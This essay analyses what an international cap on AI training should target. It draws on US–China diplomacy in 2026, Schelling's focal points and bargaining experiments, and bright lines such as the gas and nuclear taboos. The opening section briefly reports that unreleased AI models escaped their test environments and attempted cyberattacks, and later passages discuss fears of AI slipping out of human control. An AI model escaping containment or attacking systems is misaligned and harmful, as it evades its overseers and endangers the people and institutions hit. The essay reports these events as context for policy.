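# Focal points and bright lines in choosing what an international cap on AI training should prevent

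## What a cap on AI training would be meant to prevent

An international cap on AI training is a limit that two or more states agree on, above which none of them may train an AI model or let a company under its control train one. No such agreement exists. The idea has moved closer to official talks during 2026, partly because of accidents. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) recount how the heads of three leading American AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) called for slower development after unreleased models escaped their closed test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

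Governments have to decide what a cap should prevent before they can decide how high to set it. People often skip this step, which seems easy, and go straight to numbers.

### How a model is trained, and what a cap would forbid

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer combines with an input, such as a question, a picture or some program code, to produce an output. Training is the search for good values of these parameters, and developers do it in two stages.

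In pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict each next piece of a huge amount of text and other data. After each batch of predictions, the training program measures how wrong they were, works out which tiny change to each parameter would have made them less wrong, and makes those changes. After trillions of predictions the model has broad knowledge, but it mostly continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into a usable product. The developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, which sets the model tasks and rewards the attempts that succeed. Much of a current model's skill at long jobs such as writing software comes from post-training. Once the model is in use, its parameters normally stay fixed and the chips only compute answers.

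All of this consumes arithmetic. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions, and training compute is the total number of such operations that go into training a model. FLOP is a total, like kilometres driven; the speed of a chip is FLOP per second. An outsider can therefore estimate training compute without ever seeing the model:

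training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved × running time

Ten thousand chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of peak for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Someone who knows roughly how many chips a data centre holds, and how long they ran on one job, can estimate the computation used to within a factor of a few.

A training cap set in FLOP would forbid any training run that exceeds the agreed total. Companies could still buy chips, build data centres, and sell or use the models they already have. The cap would not directly limit what a model can do, because better methods (algorithmic progress) let the same compute produce a more capable model. The drafters would also have to decide whether post-training counts towards the total, since a developer close to the limit would gain from moving work into any stage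 that inspectors don't check. Instead of limiting FLOP, the parties could forbid the training of any model that scores above a set mark on a test or can perform a specified task.

### Harm, target and measured quantity

Drink-driving law separates three things that arguments about AI limits tend to run together: the harm legislators fear (death on the roads), the conduct the law tries to prevent (driving while impaired), and what police measure (alcohol in the breath). Some people drive dangerously below the limit, and a few drive tolerably above it. Legislators accept this mismatch because a numerical reading lets police settle the question at the roadside.

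The harms that people want AI never to cause differ a lot. Experts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, mentioned an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, and an incident that reaches the command systems for nuclear weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) also mentions AI helping people build biological weapons. Others are most afraid that humans will permanently lose control of AI systems.

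The target of a cap is what the parties want it to prevent, and it is the reason they give for setting the cap at a particular level. One candidate is superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Others are a model that can copy itself to new computers without help and a model that can do AI research by itself. The measured quantity is what an inspector checks, such as FLOP, a test score or the number of chips.

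Keeping these separate matters because governments can agree on one and not another. A state that worries about cyberattacks and a state that worries about losing control might both accept a ban on self-copying AI. Two states with identical fears might still disagree about which quantity to measure, since a limit on compute would burden one more than the other. The distinction also helps in assessing objections. For example, the objection that nobody knows how much compute produces superintelligence concerns how well the quantity fits the target, and it doesn't weaken the case for the target itself.

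Some candidates can be both the target of the cap and the quantity measured. Compute is both if the parties ban training above a certain number of FLOP and give no further reason. Such a treaty would be short, but each government would have no answer when people at home asked why the parties chose that number.

### The bargaining problem between the United States and China

The United States and China could each gain from a limit if an unrestrained race makes an accident more likely and the accident would hurt both. But every limit falls harder on one of them. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* puts the United States ahead in capital and compute, and China ahead in open-source models (which anyone can download and alter), power generation, the use of AI by government and industry, and popular support for the technology. A low common ceiling on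 training compute would cancel the main American advantage, while a ban on releasing powerful models openly would hurt China more.

Salib and Goldstein argue that China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI that puts it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a deal that binds both sides. Throttling here presumably means restricting China's access to advanced chips, and their subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests an exchange. Whether a deal would keep China permanently behind depends on its form. If both countries slow down by the same proportion, or both freeze where they stand, the gap between them stays. If both accept the same ceiling, the country behind can keep advancing until it reaches that ceiling, and then both stop.

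A little algebra makes the argument easier to inspect. Let S be what it is worth to Beijing to stay second without a race, L what it is worth to draw level, p the chance of drawing level in an open race, and D the damage Beijing expects that race to do. The race is then worth pL + (1 − p)S − D, and a freeze is worth S. Beijing prefers the freeze only if

D > p(L − S).

Suppose Beijing values catching up at 10 units more than staying second, and thinks it has a 40% chance of catching up. A freeze then looks attractive only if Beijing expects racing to cause more than 4 units of damage. If throttling cuts its chance to 10%, that threshold falls to 1 unit, which is the case for threatening to throttle.

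Washington makes a similar calculation about a common ceiling under which China eventually catches up. Let H be the value of keeping the lead, E the value of parity and D′ the damage Washington expects from racing. Washington prefers the ceiling only if D′ > (1 − p)(H − E). With the same 10 units at stake, throttling raises the threshold for D′ from 6 to 9. So throttling makes a common ceiling less acceptable to Washington, even as it makes a freeze more acceptable to Beijing. The model is crude, and each side's real estimate of p is private, but it suggests that throttling helps mostly with deals that favour the United States.

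Two accounts suggest how China sees it. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a panel covered by VOA that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, which is a high p in the terms above. In the Townhall opinion piece *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union took to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". A remark from one unnamed official or adviser is thin evidence, but it closely fits Salib and Goldstein's premise.

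Throttling has already begun, which complicates its use as a threat. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil and caps the compute that Chinese firms can rent abroad. A restriction wins concessions only if the other side believes it will be lifted in return. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave no sign that the US would lift its restrictions. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

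When any of several limits would be better than none, the parties need a reason to settle on the same one. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that parties can settle on a focal point, an outcome they converge on because each expects the others to expect it.

### Where the talks stood at the end of November 2026

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited the White House on 24 September, where he urged safeguards while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump as saying before the visit that he wanted to leave the matter "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

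Late on 25 September the White House published its list of the summit's outcomes, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes its AI passage next to the Chinese State Council's. The two match closely, except that Washington now calls the technology "super intelligence". Both include a standing dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in or by November, and a channel for telling each other about incidents.

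Nobody said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed this out at once, and on 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the definition was still undecided, as was who would staff the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought a likely trigger was an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country.

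In a speech in early November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. This is closer to the subject of a training cap than anything in the September texts, but it does not commit either side to a limit.

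The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in the same city, Trump said he opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later in Washington, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no details on their content, timing or application.

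These statements are less contradictory than they look. Trump rejects rules written by a global body but has left room for an arrangement between Washington and Beijing. China's foreign ministry said on 28 September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China would also keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

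Bessent reported one substantive result from Shenzhen, an agreement between the leaders that no major military operation should start without a human involved. No written statement after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi and President Joe Biden had similarly agreed in Lima in November 2024 that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) starts from that accord. A separate dialogue between officials was due on 27 November under the trade-talks mechanism, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from UDN, a Taiwanese news group.

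Britain is seeking a wider agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that he would pursue it through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists its four guardrails: AI that does what people want and that they can stop, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit with protection against misuse. Burnham's main worry is AI that builds better AI without human direction. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, told him in a letter that it believes capabilities could outrun oversight, though it is "highly uncertain". He hopes countries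 will sign the compact at a summit in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), but he conceded that the world could not wait that long to act.

None of these is a training cap. Sorting them by harm, target and measured quantity shows how far the governments have got.

| Initiative | Harm feared | Target | Measured quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
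| Lima accord, November 2024 | Nuclear use without a human decision | AI in control of that decision | None announced |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Serious AI incidents | None | Threshold for a warning undecided |
| Shenzhen military understanding, November 2026 | Military action that no human chose | AI launching major operations alone | None announced |
| US–China "joint guardrails", November 2026 | AI that is "too super", in Trump's words | None announced | None announced |
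| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | AI outrunning human oversight | AI outside human control | None yet; the institute is to publish draft standards |

### Three tests for a target

A good target for a cap has to do well on three counts, and the same three apply to every candidate.

Ease of agreement is how likely rival governments are to choose the same target when each is guessing what the other will accept. Agreement is easier if both governments understand the words the same way and the burden does not fall mainly on one side. "Human control" does well on this criterion. American and Chinese leaders have endorsed a version of it twice, under two US presidents, and Britain has built its proposal around it.

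A line is easy to monitor if each side can tell, early enough to respond, that the other has crossed it. "Human control" is hard to monitor because no instrument measures it. Compute is easier, but not as easy as the formula for FLOP suggests. Chris Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, cites estimates that chips rented abroad supply a fifth of the AI compute of Chinese technology firms. ChinaTalk puts their share of China's AI compute at two-fifths. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but if analysts who follow this trade closely can differ by a factor of two, an inspector would need access to data centres in third countries as well as in China.

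A line is easy to defend publicly if a leader can explain it at home in a sentence or two, including why it isn't set a little further on. Trump would have to explain it to an audience he has told that the United States will not let anyone "stifle" the technology. Some American politicians already describe the limit they want in a few words. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to "ban artificial superintelligence", VOA reported. A limit in FLOP seems much harder to rally the public behind, even though it is the one an inspector could check.

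## Focal points in bargaining

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) uses focal points to explain how rivals who want different deals can still reach an agreement. Schelling tried the idea out with informal questions, and economists have since tested it in the laboratory.

### Why a conspicuous outcome can settle a bargain

Schelling starts from bargains in which many outcomes would suit both sides better than failure. For example, a buyer might be willing to pay up to $11,000 for a car that the seller would sell for as little as $9,000. Both would prefer any price in between to no sale, which makes it hard to settle on one. At any of those prices, the buyer could push for less and the seller could push for more, because each would rather give way than lose the sale, and each knows or suspects this about the other.

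So each side's best move depends on what it expects of the other. The seller should hold out for $10,400 if he expects the buyer to give in, and should drop the price if he doesn't. But the buyer is also guessing what the seller will do, so the seller has to guess what the buyer thinks he will accept, and so on without end. The two limits don't determine the price, even if both people know them.

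Schelling proposes that a conspicuous outcome lets each side stop guessing what the other will accept. An outcome can stand out because it is simple, unique or symmetrical, or because an earlier deal used it. It need not be fair. A side can defend it by asking, in Schelling's words, "If not here, where?" The side that does worse may accept it because it can't name another outcome that both sides would think of and expect each other to hold to.

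He cites the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration, which helped war-damaged countries in the 1940s, as an example. Governments proposed many formulas for sharing its costs and settled on 1% of gross national product, about the simplest formula and the roundest number available. The United States also preferred this formula, so the case can't separate the effect of a round number from the influence of the richest member.

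The first premise, that both sides would prefer any of several agreements to no agreement, is the shakiest for AI. If Beijing would rather race than accept any cap on offer, a focal point can't help, because no cap is acceptable to both sides.

### Schelling's questions

Schelling tested whether people can find a common answer without talking. He gave a list of puzzles to what he called an unscientific sample, many of them Yale students. Respondents knew they would win only if their answers matched.

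| Task | Most common answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Tick one of sixteen squares in a grid | Upper left corner | 24 of 41 |
| Split $100 into two piles | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 |
| Write any positive number | 1 | About two-fifths |
| Choose a place to meet in New York City | Information booth, Grand Central Station | More than half |
| Choose a time for that meeting | Noon | Nearly everyone |

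If two people ticked squares at random, they would pick the same one 1 time in 16. At the rates Schelling reported, they would match at least 1 time in 3.

His experiments with maps show that a meeting place must be unique as well as prominent. On a map with one house and many crossroads, eleven people went to the house and met, while the four who headed for a crossroads each chose a different one. If the map has several houses, a house is no longer useful as a meeting place, however much houses stand out. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, found that players readily converge on the odd one out in a list of two obscure American presidents and the Chinese city of Tianjin, but not when some of the options are famous.

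*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) tested whether people just name the first thing that comes to mind by putting the same questions to people with and without a reason to match. The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) describes the result. People who simply had to name a year or an English city often gave their year of birth or their home town. People who would earn money by matching a stranger asked themselves what the other person would say, and mostly answered 1990, which was then the current year, and London.

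That kind of reasoning needs shared knowledge. Schelling later told the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, that Grand Central had been a popular answer because student couples in New England met in New York, and the trains all went to Grand Central. They met there because most male students attended men's colleges and most female students attended women's colleges. When he asked later students the same question, they almost never gave that answer.

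### Two states and two targets

In the puzzles so far, nobody cares which answer wins, but states do care which target a cap adopts. Suppose two states, Arden and Belmark, are negotiating a cap. Arden prefers target A, perhaps a limit on training compute, and Belmark prefers target B, perhaps a ban on models that can copy themselves. If both propose the same target, the state that prefers it gets 3 and the other gets 2. If they propose different targets, there is no cap and both get 0.

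Suppose they must propose at the same moment and nothing marks out either target. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing its own strategy alone. "Both propose A" and "both propose B" are both equilibria, but the states have no basis for choosing between them. The only equilibrium that treats the two alike is a mixed one, in which each state picks its proposal at random with fixed odds.

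Let q be the chance that Belmark proposes A. Arden expects 3q from proposing A and 2(1 − q) from proposing B. Arden will randomise only if these are equal, so 3q = 2(1 − q) and q = 2/5. Belmark therefore insists on its own favourite with probability 3/5, and by the same reasoning so does Arden. The results follow:

- chance that both propose A: 3/5 × 2/5 = 6/25
- chance that both propose B: 2/5 × 3/5 = 6/25
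- chance of any agreement: 12/25, or 48%
- expected payoff for each state: 3 × 2/5 = 1.2

Each state would get 2 if it could be sure of agreement on the target it likes less, but by trying for 3 it ends up with 1.2.

Now suppose A is conspicuous, perhaps because an earlier treaty used it or because it is the only target that both governments' officials have discussed before. Let r be Belmark's estimate of the chance that Arden proposes A. Belmark expects 2r from proposing A and 3(1 − r) from proposing B, so it does better with A if r exceeds 3/5. Arden does better with A if it puts the chance that Belmark proposes A above 2/5. If the focal point raises both estimates above these thresholds, both governments propose A and the payoffs are 3 and 2, even though Belmark would still rather agree on B.

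The greater the conflict, the more confident the state that the focal point disfavours must be before accepting it. The required confidence equals the larger payoff divided by the sum of the two. With payoffs of 10 and 1 instead of 3 and 2, Belmark would have to be 91% sure that Arden would choose the focal point before choosing it too.

Schelling tried almost exactly this game, with dollar prizes. If both players said heads, A got $3 and B got $2, and if both said tails the prizes were reversed. Of the 22 people in each role, 16 A players and 15 B players said heads, so most B players accepted the smaller prize. At those rates a random pair would agree 58% of the time, which is more than 48%. But average winnings would be $1.66 for A and $1.25 for B, and B would have averaged the same if both players had tossed coins. Enough people in each role said tails to eliminate B's share of the gain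 from agreeing more often.

### Small conflicts, large failures

Controlled experiments have given Schelling's idea less support than his own questions did. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich 2008) compared games that differed only in whether the two players' prizes were equal. In one, Crawford and colleagues told people to imagine that they had a University of Chicago student as a partner, and that each of them had to choose a Chicago skyscraper to go to. When the prizes were equal, 90% of 60 people chose the Sears Tower. When the prizes were slightly unequal, 60% of 99 people did. Two people drawn at random from the first group would have an 82% chance of meeting, and two from the second group would have about a 52% chance, close to the 50% expected if each picked between two buildings at random.

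Another of their games used plain labels, X and Y. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020), a review of the field, reports the results. When every prize was $5, 76% of players chose X, enough for a random pair to match 64% of the time. When the experimenters raised one player's prize for agreeing on X to $5.10, and the other's prize for agreeing on Y to $5.10, the share choosing X fell to 52% and the matching rate to 38%. Oddly, the players who stood to gain more from X chose it less often than the others. With prizes of $6 or $10 against $5, most players on both sides chose the label that paid them more, and pairs matched 46% or 47% of the time.

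Cues worked better when the game looked like a division of property. *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) gave each pair of players a board with a base for each player and discs worth different sums of money. Each player privately claimed discs, and if both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. A disc's position did not affect its value, but when one disc lay near each base, players tended to claim the one near their own. With discs worth 6 and 5, 76% of players on the left and 78% on the right did so. Pairs collected 65% of the available money, compared with 49% when both discs lay midway between the bases.

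The layout helped less as the discs became more unequal in value. With discs worth 8 and 3, it raised the share collected from 46% to 51%. With discs worth 10 and 1, the difference (35% against 37%) was negligible. We would expect this from the Arden and Belmark arithmetic, since the disfavoured player needs to be surer of what the other will do before settling for less.

Two governments that must both name the same target are in the position of the players choosing between X and Y, where a 2% difference in prizes was enough to make a good focal point fail. Governments dividing up something countable, such as a quota of chips, are closer to the players with the discs.

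Robert Sugden, Mehta and Starmer had earlier studied bargaining with two conspicuous outcomes. They dealt two players four cards each from a pack of aces and twos. Four aces together were worth £10, and each player had to claim a share of the money without talking to the other. When each held two aces, 95% asked for £5. When one player held one ace and the other held three, they could split the money equally or in proportion to their aces. About half the players in each position still asked for £5, while a third of those with one ace asked for £2.50. Only 12% of those with three aces asked for the full £7.50, and twice as many asked for £6.

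### Negotiators can talk

Focal points may seem irrelevant to diplomats, who can talk to each other. Two people who can phone each other don't need an obvious meeting place like Grand Central Station, and Washington and Beijing can discuss which target they want.

Schelling had two replies. One concerns where concessions stop. Being able to talk doesn't remove the original difficulty, which is that each side knows the other would give more ground. Someone who has demanded 60% and comes down to 50% can dig in there, because everyone can see why 50% might be the last offer. Someone who comes down to 49% has no such reason to stop at 49 rather than 48, and the other side will expect the slide to continue. A side that wants to concede something without seeming to surrender therefore needs a visible place to stop. (Whether both sides then respect that place once a deal is in force is a separate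 matter.)

His other reply is that a deadline makes talks end as a game without communication. If talks must end at midnight, each side makes its final move at the last moment without seeing the other's. A side that expects the focal point to favour it at that moment can stall until then, and if both sides know this, neither will accept less beforehand than the focal point would give it.

Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, tested whether cues still work when players can negotiate. They used the board with discs again, but gave each pair 90 seconds to make and withdraw claims that both players could see. A pair closed a deal when both players ticked a box. The 312 students, at the University of East Anglia, earned about £15 each on average. The table compares some of the results with those of the silent version, showing the share of the available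 money that pairs collected.

| Disc values | Silent, discs midway | Silent, one disc near each base | Talking, discs midway | Talking, one disc near each base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | 49% | 65% | 96% | 97% |
| 8 and 3 | 46% | 51% | 80% | 76% |

Different students played the silent games, so small differences between the two halves mean little, but the main result is clear. When the discs were nearly equal, being able to make offers almost completely solved the problem of reaching a deal, and the layout did not make a deal more likely. If the deadline argument were fully correct, talking should have made much less difference.

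The layout still influenced who got more. With discs worth £6 and £5, 58% of pairs gave the £6 disc to the player it lay nearer, and 39% gave it to the other player. With discs worth £8 and £3, 39% gave the £8 disc to the nearer player and 35% to the other, and almost a quarter of pairs failed to agree. So the layout had less influence in the game where players found it harder to agree.

An equal split attracted players much more strongly than any cue did. In one game the discs were worth £10 in total, and if each player took the nearer ones, one would get £4 and the other £6. Only 12.5% of pairs did that, while 79% split the money £5 each. When the layout suggested a split of £3 and £7, nobody followed it.

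Isoni and colleagues conclude in their review that cues of this kind may have only a second-order effect once people can bargain openly. That seems right for this design, but the design is a weak test of where concessions stop. With two discs there are only two sensible deals, so players can't concede in small steps, such as from 50 to 49 to 48. An older experiment by Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf, also covered in the review, is a better test. Pairs bargained over 100 lottery tickets, each of which gave its holder a 1% chance of a prize, and the two players' prizes could differ. Players who knew only their own prize usually split the tickets 50–50. Players who knew both prizes often split them so that each could expect to win the same amount of money. Both groups could have agreed on any split, but their deals clustered around equal tickets or equal expected winnings.

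In a training cap, an equal ceiling for both countries is like an equal split of the tickets, and an equal sacrifice from each is like equal expected winnings. Because the countries start from different positions, an equal ceiling would require unequal sacrifices, and each government can sincerely call the version it prefers fair.

Talking also gives an advantage to whoever speaks first or alone. In a game with prizes of 600 and 200 points, Russell Cooper and colleagues found that pairs reached one player's preferred outcome 19% of the time. When that player could send one non-binding message, they reached it 96% of the time. Schelling found something similar with a choice among five letters. One player proposed R, and the rules then forbade further communication. Five of the eight people who had proposed R chose it, as did eight of the nine who had only heard the proposal. This suggests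 that the first concrete text proposed for a training cap may have considerable influence, whoever writes it.

A mediator's text might also serve as a focal point. Schelling described the owner and the finder of a lost $16 disputing the finder's reward, and had a respected outsider suggest $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder. All 15 respondents, whichever side they were on, claimed exactly the amount suggested for them. Britain's proposal for a Manchester Compact could serve the same purpose if Washington and Beijing accepted Britain as neutral.

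The information negotiators are given also affects which outcome seems obvious. Schelling asked pairs to share a $25 tax bill without talking, and told them that one earned $100 a year and the other $150. Most divided the bill in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When he added figures on family size and spending habits, most people chose an equal split, apparently because the extra facts made the proportional split less obvious. He concluded that much of the skill in bargaining lies in framing the question, and that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious answer can obscure it with definitions. Officials who open talks on a cap with tables of chip counts will probably end up discussing shares of compute. If they open with reports of AI agents breaking into websites, a ban on some dangerous ability will seem the natural subject.

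### From students to governments

The experiments are good evidence that people converge on conspicuous outcomes that have no other merit, and that they do so less as their interests diverge. It is harder to say whether governments would behave like students playing for a few pounds. The two groups differ in several ways, and the evidence on how those differences matter is mixed.

The obvious difference between these games and negotiations over a cap is the stakes. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) ran games like Crawford's with the prizes cut to a tenth and with the prizes tripled. Higher stakes made people converge more when their interests coincided, but made no difference when the prizes were unequal. Even the tripled prizes were tiny compared with the future of an industry, so this result is only a reason not to assume that high stakes alone will bring rivals together.

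Governments also decide in committees, and the evidence on teams is mildly encouraging. When Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng had pairs of people play as a single side, the pairs found the focal point more often than individuals did, especially when the prizes differed little.

Culture and secrecy point the other way. Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing ran a game with American and Indian players, in which one outcome paid both sides equally and two paid them unequally. Indians were more likely than Americans to follow a hint towards an unequal outcome, and Americans responded more strongly to a hint towards the equal one. The same hint can therefore carry different weight in two countries, and nobody knows how American and Chinese officials would respond to one. Players in the laboratory also usually know each other's prizes, whereas Washington and Beijing can only estimate what a given cap is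 worth to the other. In a later version of the disc game, players who did not know which disc was worth more to whom followed the layout less often than players who knew that their interests coincided.

Students in the laboratory also cannot cheat. When two of them tick the box, the computer pays them what they agreed, and neither can secretly keep claiming the other's disc. The results are therefore evidence about how easily governments could agree on a target, but not about how they would check that it was being met.

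Sugden, in an interview with the American Economic Association, suggested that the superpowers may have followed a tacit focal point during the Cold War. The United States stayed out when Soviet troops invaded Hungary in 1956, and the Soviet Union backed down over Cuba in 1962, as if each had accepted the other's sphere of influence. This is plausible, but fear of nuclear war would also explain the restraint in both cases. Schelling thought his analysis did little to help anyone estimate how likely adversaries are to agree on limits to a war, but was useful for showing where to look for the terms.

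## Bright lines and why some of them hold

Each government that settles on a limit can gain by slightly exceeding it, so the limit lasts only if the other side can see the excess and thinks even a small one is worth a quarrel. Some limits have survived for decades without a treaty, while others written into treaties led to years of accusations. Schelling's explanation is that limits last better when they are bright lines.

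### Four words for a limit

A bright line is a limit marked so clearly that both sides can tell whether anyone has crossed it, with no natural stopping place just beyond it. The lack of a stopping place is what makes a crossing serious. If troops cross a river that marks a border, nothing on the far bank shows where they mean to stop, so the country they have entered has to treat the first kilometre as the start of a larger advance. Crossing a line in an open field, ten metres from another line that would have done just as well, wouldn't provoke the same reaction.

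People often use three related terms interchangeably. Each example below fits only its own row.

| Term | What makes it one | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Focal point | Each party expects the others to expect it | Meeting at the Grand Central information booth |
| Red line | A party declares that it will not tolerate the crossing | President Obama's 2012 warning to Syria about "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons |
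| Threshold | A rule begins to apply at a value on a continuous scale | The £50,270 of income at which higher-rate tax begins in England |
| Bright line | Anyone can see a crossing, and nothing just beyond it marks a place to stop | A recovering alcoholic's private rule of no drink at all |

Many real limits belong in several rows. A ban on all nuclear explosions is both a bright line and a threshold set at zero explosive force. A government can declare a red line anywhere, but declaring it doesn't help anyone see whether a rival has crossed it.

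### Differences of kind

The European armies of the Second World War had poison gas but did not use it on each other's troops. Schelling (1957), in *Bargaining, communication, and limited war*, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, asked why they used none at all. He listed other rules they might have followed, such as using gas only against soldiers, only in defence, only in shells, or only after a warning. Several might have been more neutral in their effect on the war. But a rule allowing some gas would have had to settle how much, where and in what circumstances, and enemies who were barely in contact could not negotiate those details. With a rule of no gas, neither side had to guess them. If the two sides had guessed at different rules, the first misunderstanding might have ended all restraint.

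The main European powers had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed the use of gas in war, but Schelling doubted that this explains much of their restraint. In a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, he argues that the protocol only offered a rule that both sides could keep if they chose, and that only the threat of reply in kind enforced it. Japan's use of gas in China, against an army that could hardly reply, fits this view. Fear of a reply explains why each side held back, but not why they held back completely, which the difference between "none" and "some" accounts for.

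Schelling also proposed testing the idea by offering a prize to people who, without conferring, write down the same limit on the use of nuclear weapons. The limit could restrict the size of the weapons, the targets, the rate of use, who may fire them, or anything else. He predicted that people who wrote something simple and absolute would find partners, and that people who wrote anything more elaborate would find few or none. He reported no results, although his puzzles with maps point the same way.

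A limit of degree is also easier to erode in small steps, because no single step is worth resisting. Suppose two countries agree to keep some activity at or below 100 units. Each extra unit does 1 unit of harm to the other country, and answering a breach, by retaliating or leaving the agreement, does 10 units of harm to the country that answers. If one country goes to 108, the other loses 8 units by tolerating the breach and 10 by answering it. The same is true of the moves from 108 to 116 and from 116 to 124. After seven such steps the injured country has lost 56 units to avoid losing 10. It would have done better to answer the first step, and may well have known this. But it had to convince its rival that this was the step it would answer, which was hard because 108 looks much like 116.

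Now suppose the limit is zero, and both sides expect the whole restraint to collapse if either breaks it. A breach of 1 unit then threatens a loss of perhaps 100, so it is worth giving up 10 to respond, and the rival can work this out in advance. The two cases differ only in what each side expects to follow a breach. In Schelling's view, a limit gets its authority from these expectations, and a physical feature such as a river only gives them something to attach to.

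The Korean War shows how artificial such a feature can be. The United States never bombed airbases in China. Chinese aircraft on their way to attack American forces touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips so that the raids would count as coming from Korea. In Indochina, Washington sent the French equipment but no troops. An economist could argue that equipment and soldiers substitute for each other, so the distinction had little military meaning. But it let the United States help without suggesting that more would follow. Once it had sent any soldiers, no particular number would have been an obvious place to stop.

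### Nuclear weapons as a class apart

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Schelling's Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), treats the line against using them as the most important bright line of all, and one without a physical basis. By the end of the 1950s the smallest nuclear weapons had less explosive force than the largest conventional ones. John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, complained in 1953 of a "false distinction" and wanted to remove the taboo. His complaint was reasonable if damage is what matters.

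One reply was that nuclear weapons are simply different and that no argument is needed. The other was that once armies had used a small nuclear weapon, nothing would mark the size at which to stop, so the only stable limit was to use none. Opponents of the neutron bomb, a small weapon that kills mainly by radiation and does comparatively little damage to buildings, used this argument in the early 1960s and again in the 1970s. They feared the bomb because it was mild enough that armies would be tempted to use it. Arms-control specialists also dismissed, without discussion, a scheme to make electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in caverns. So a bright line may forbid some harmless things, and its defenders have to accept that loss.

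The best evidence that the line against using nuclear weapons influenced governments comes from wars against countries that had none and could not have replied in kind. The United States kept to the line in Korea and Vietnam, and the Soviet Union kept to it while losing in Afghanistan. Other explanations are possible, such as concern about allies' reactions or a lack of suitable targets. Schelling also cites Soviet military spending. In the 1960s the official Soviet position was that any war in Europe would be nuclear, yet Moscow spent heavily on aircraft to deliver conventional bombs, which would have been useless in such a war.

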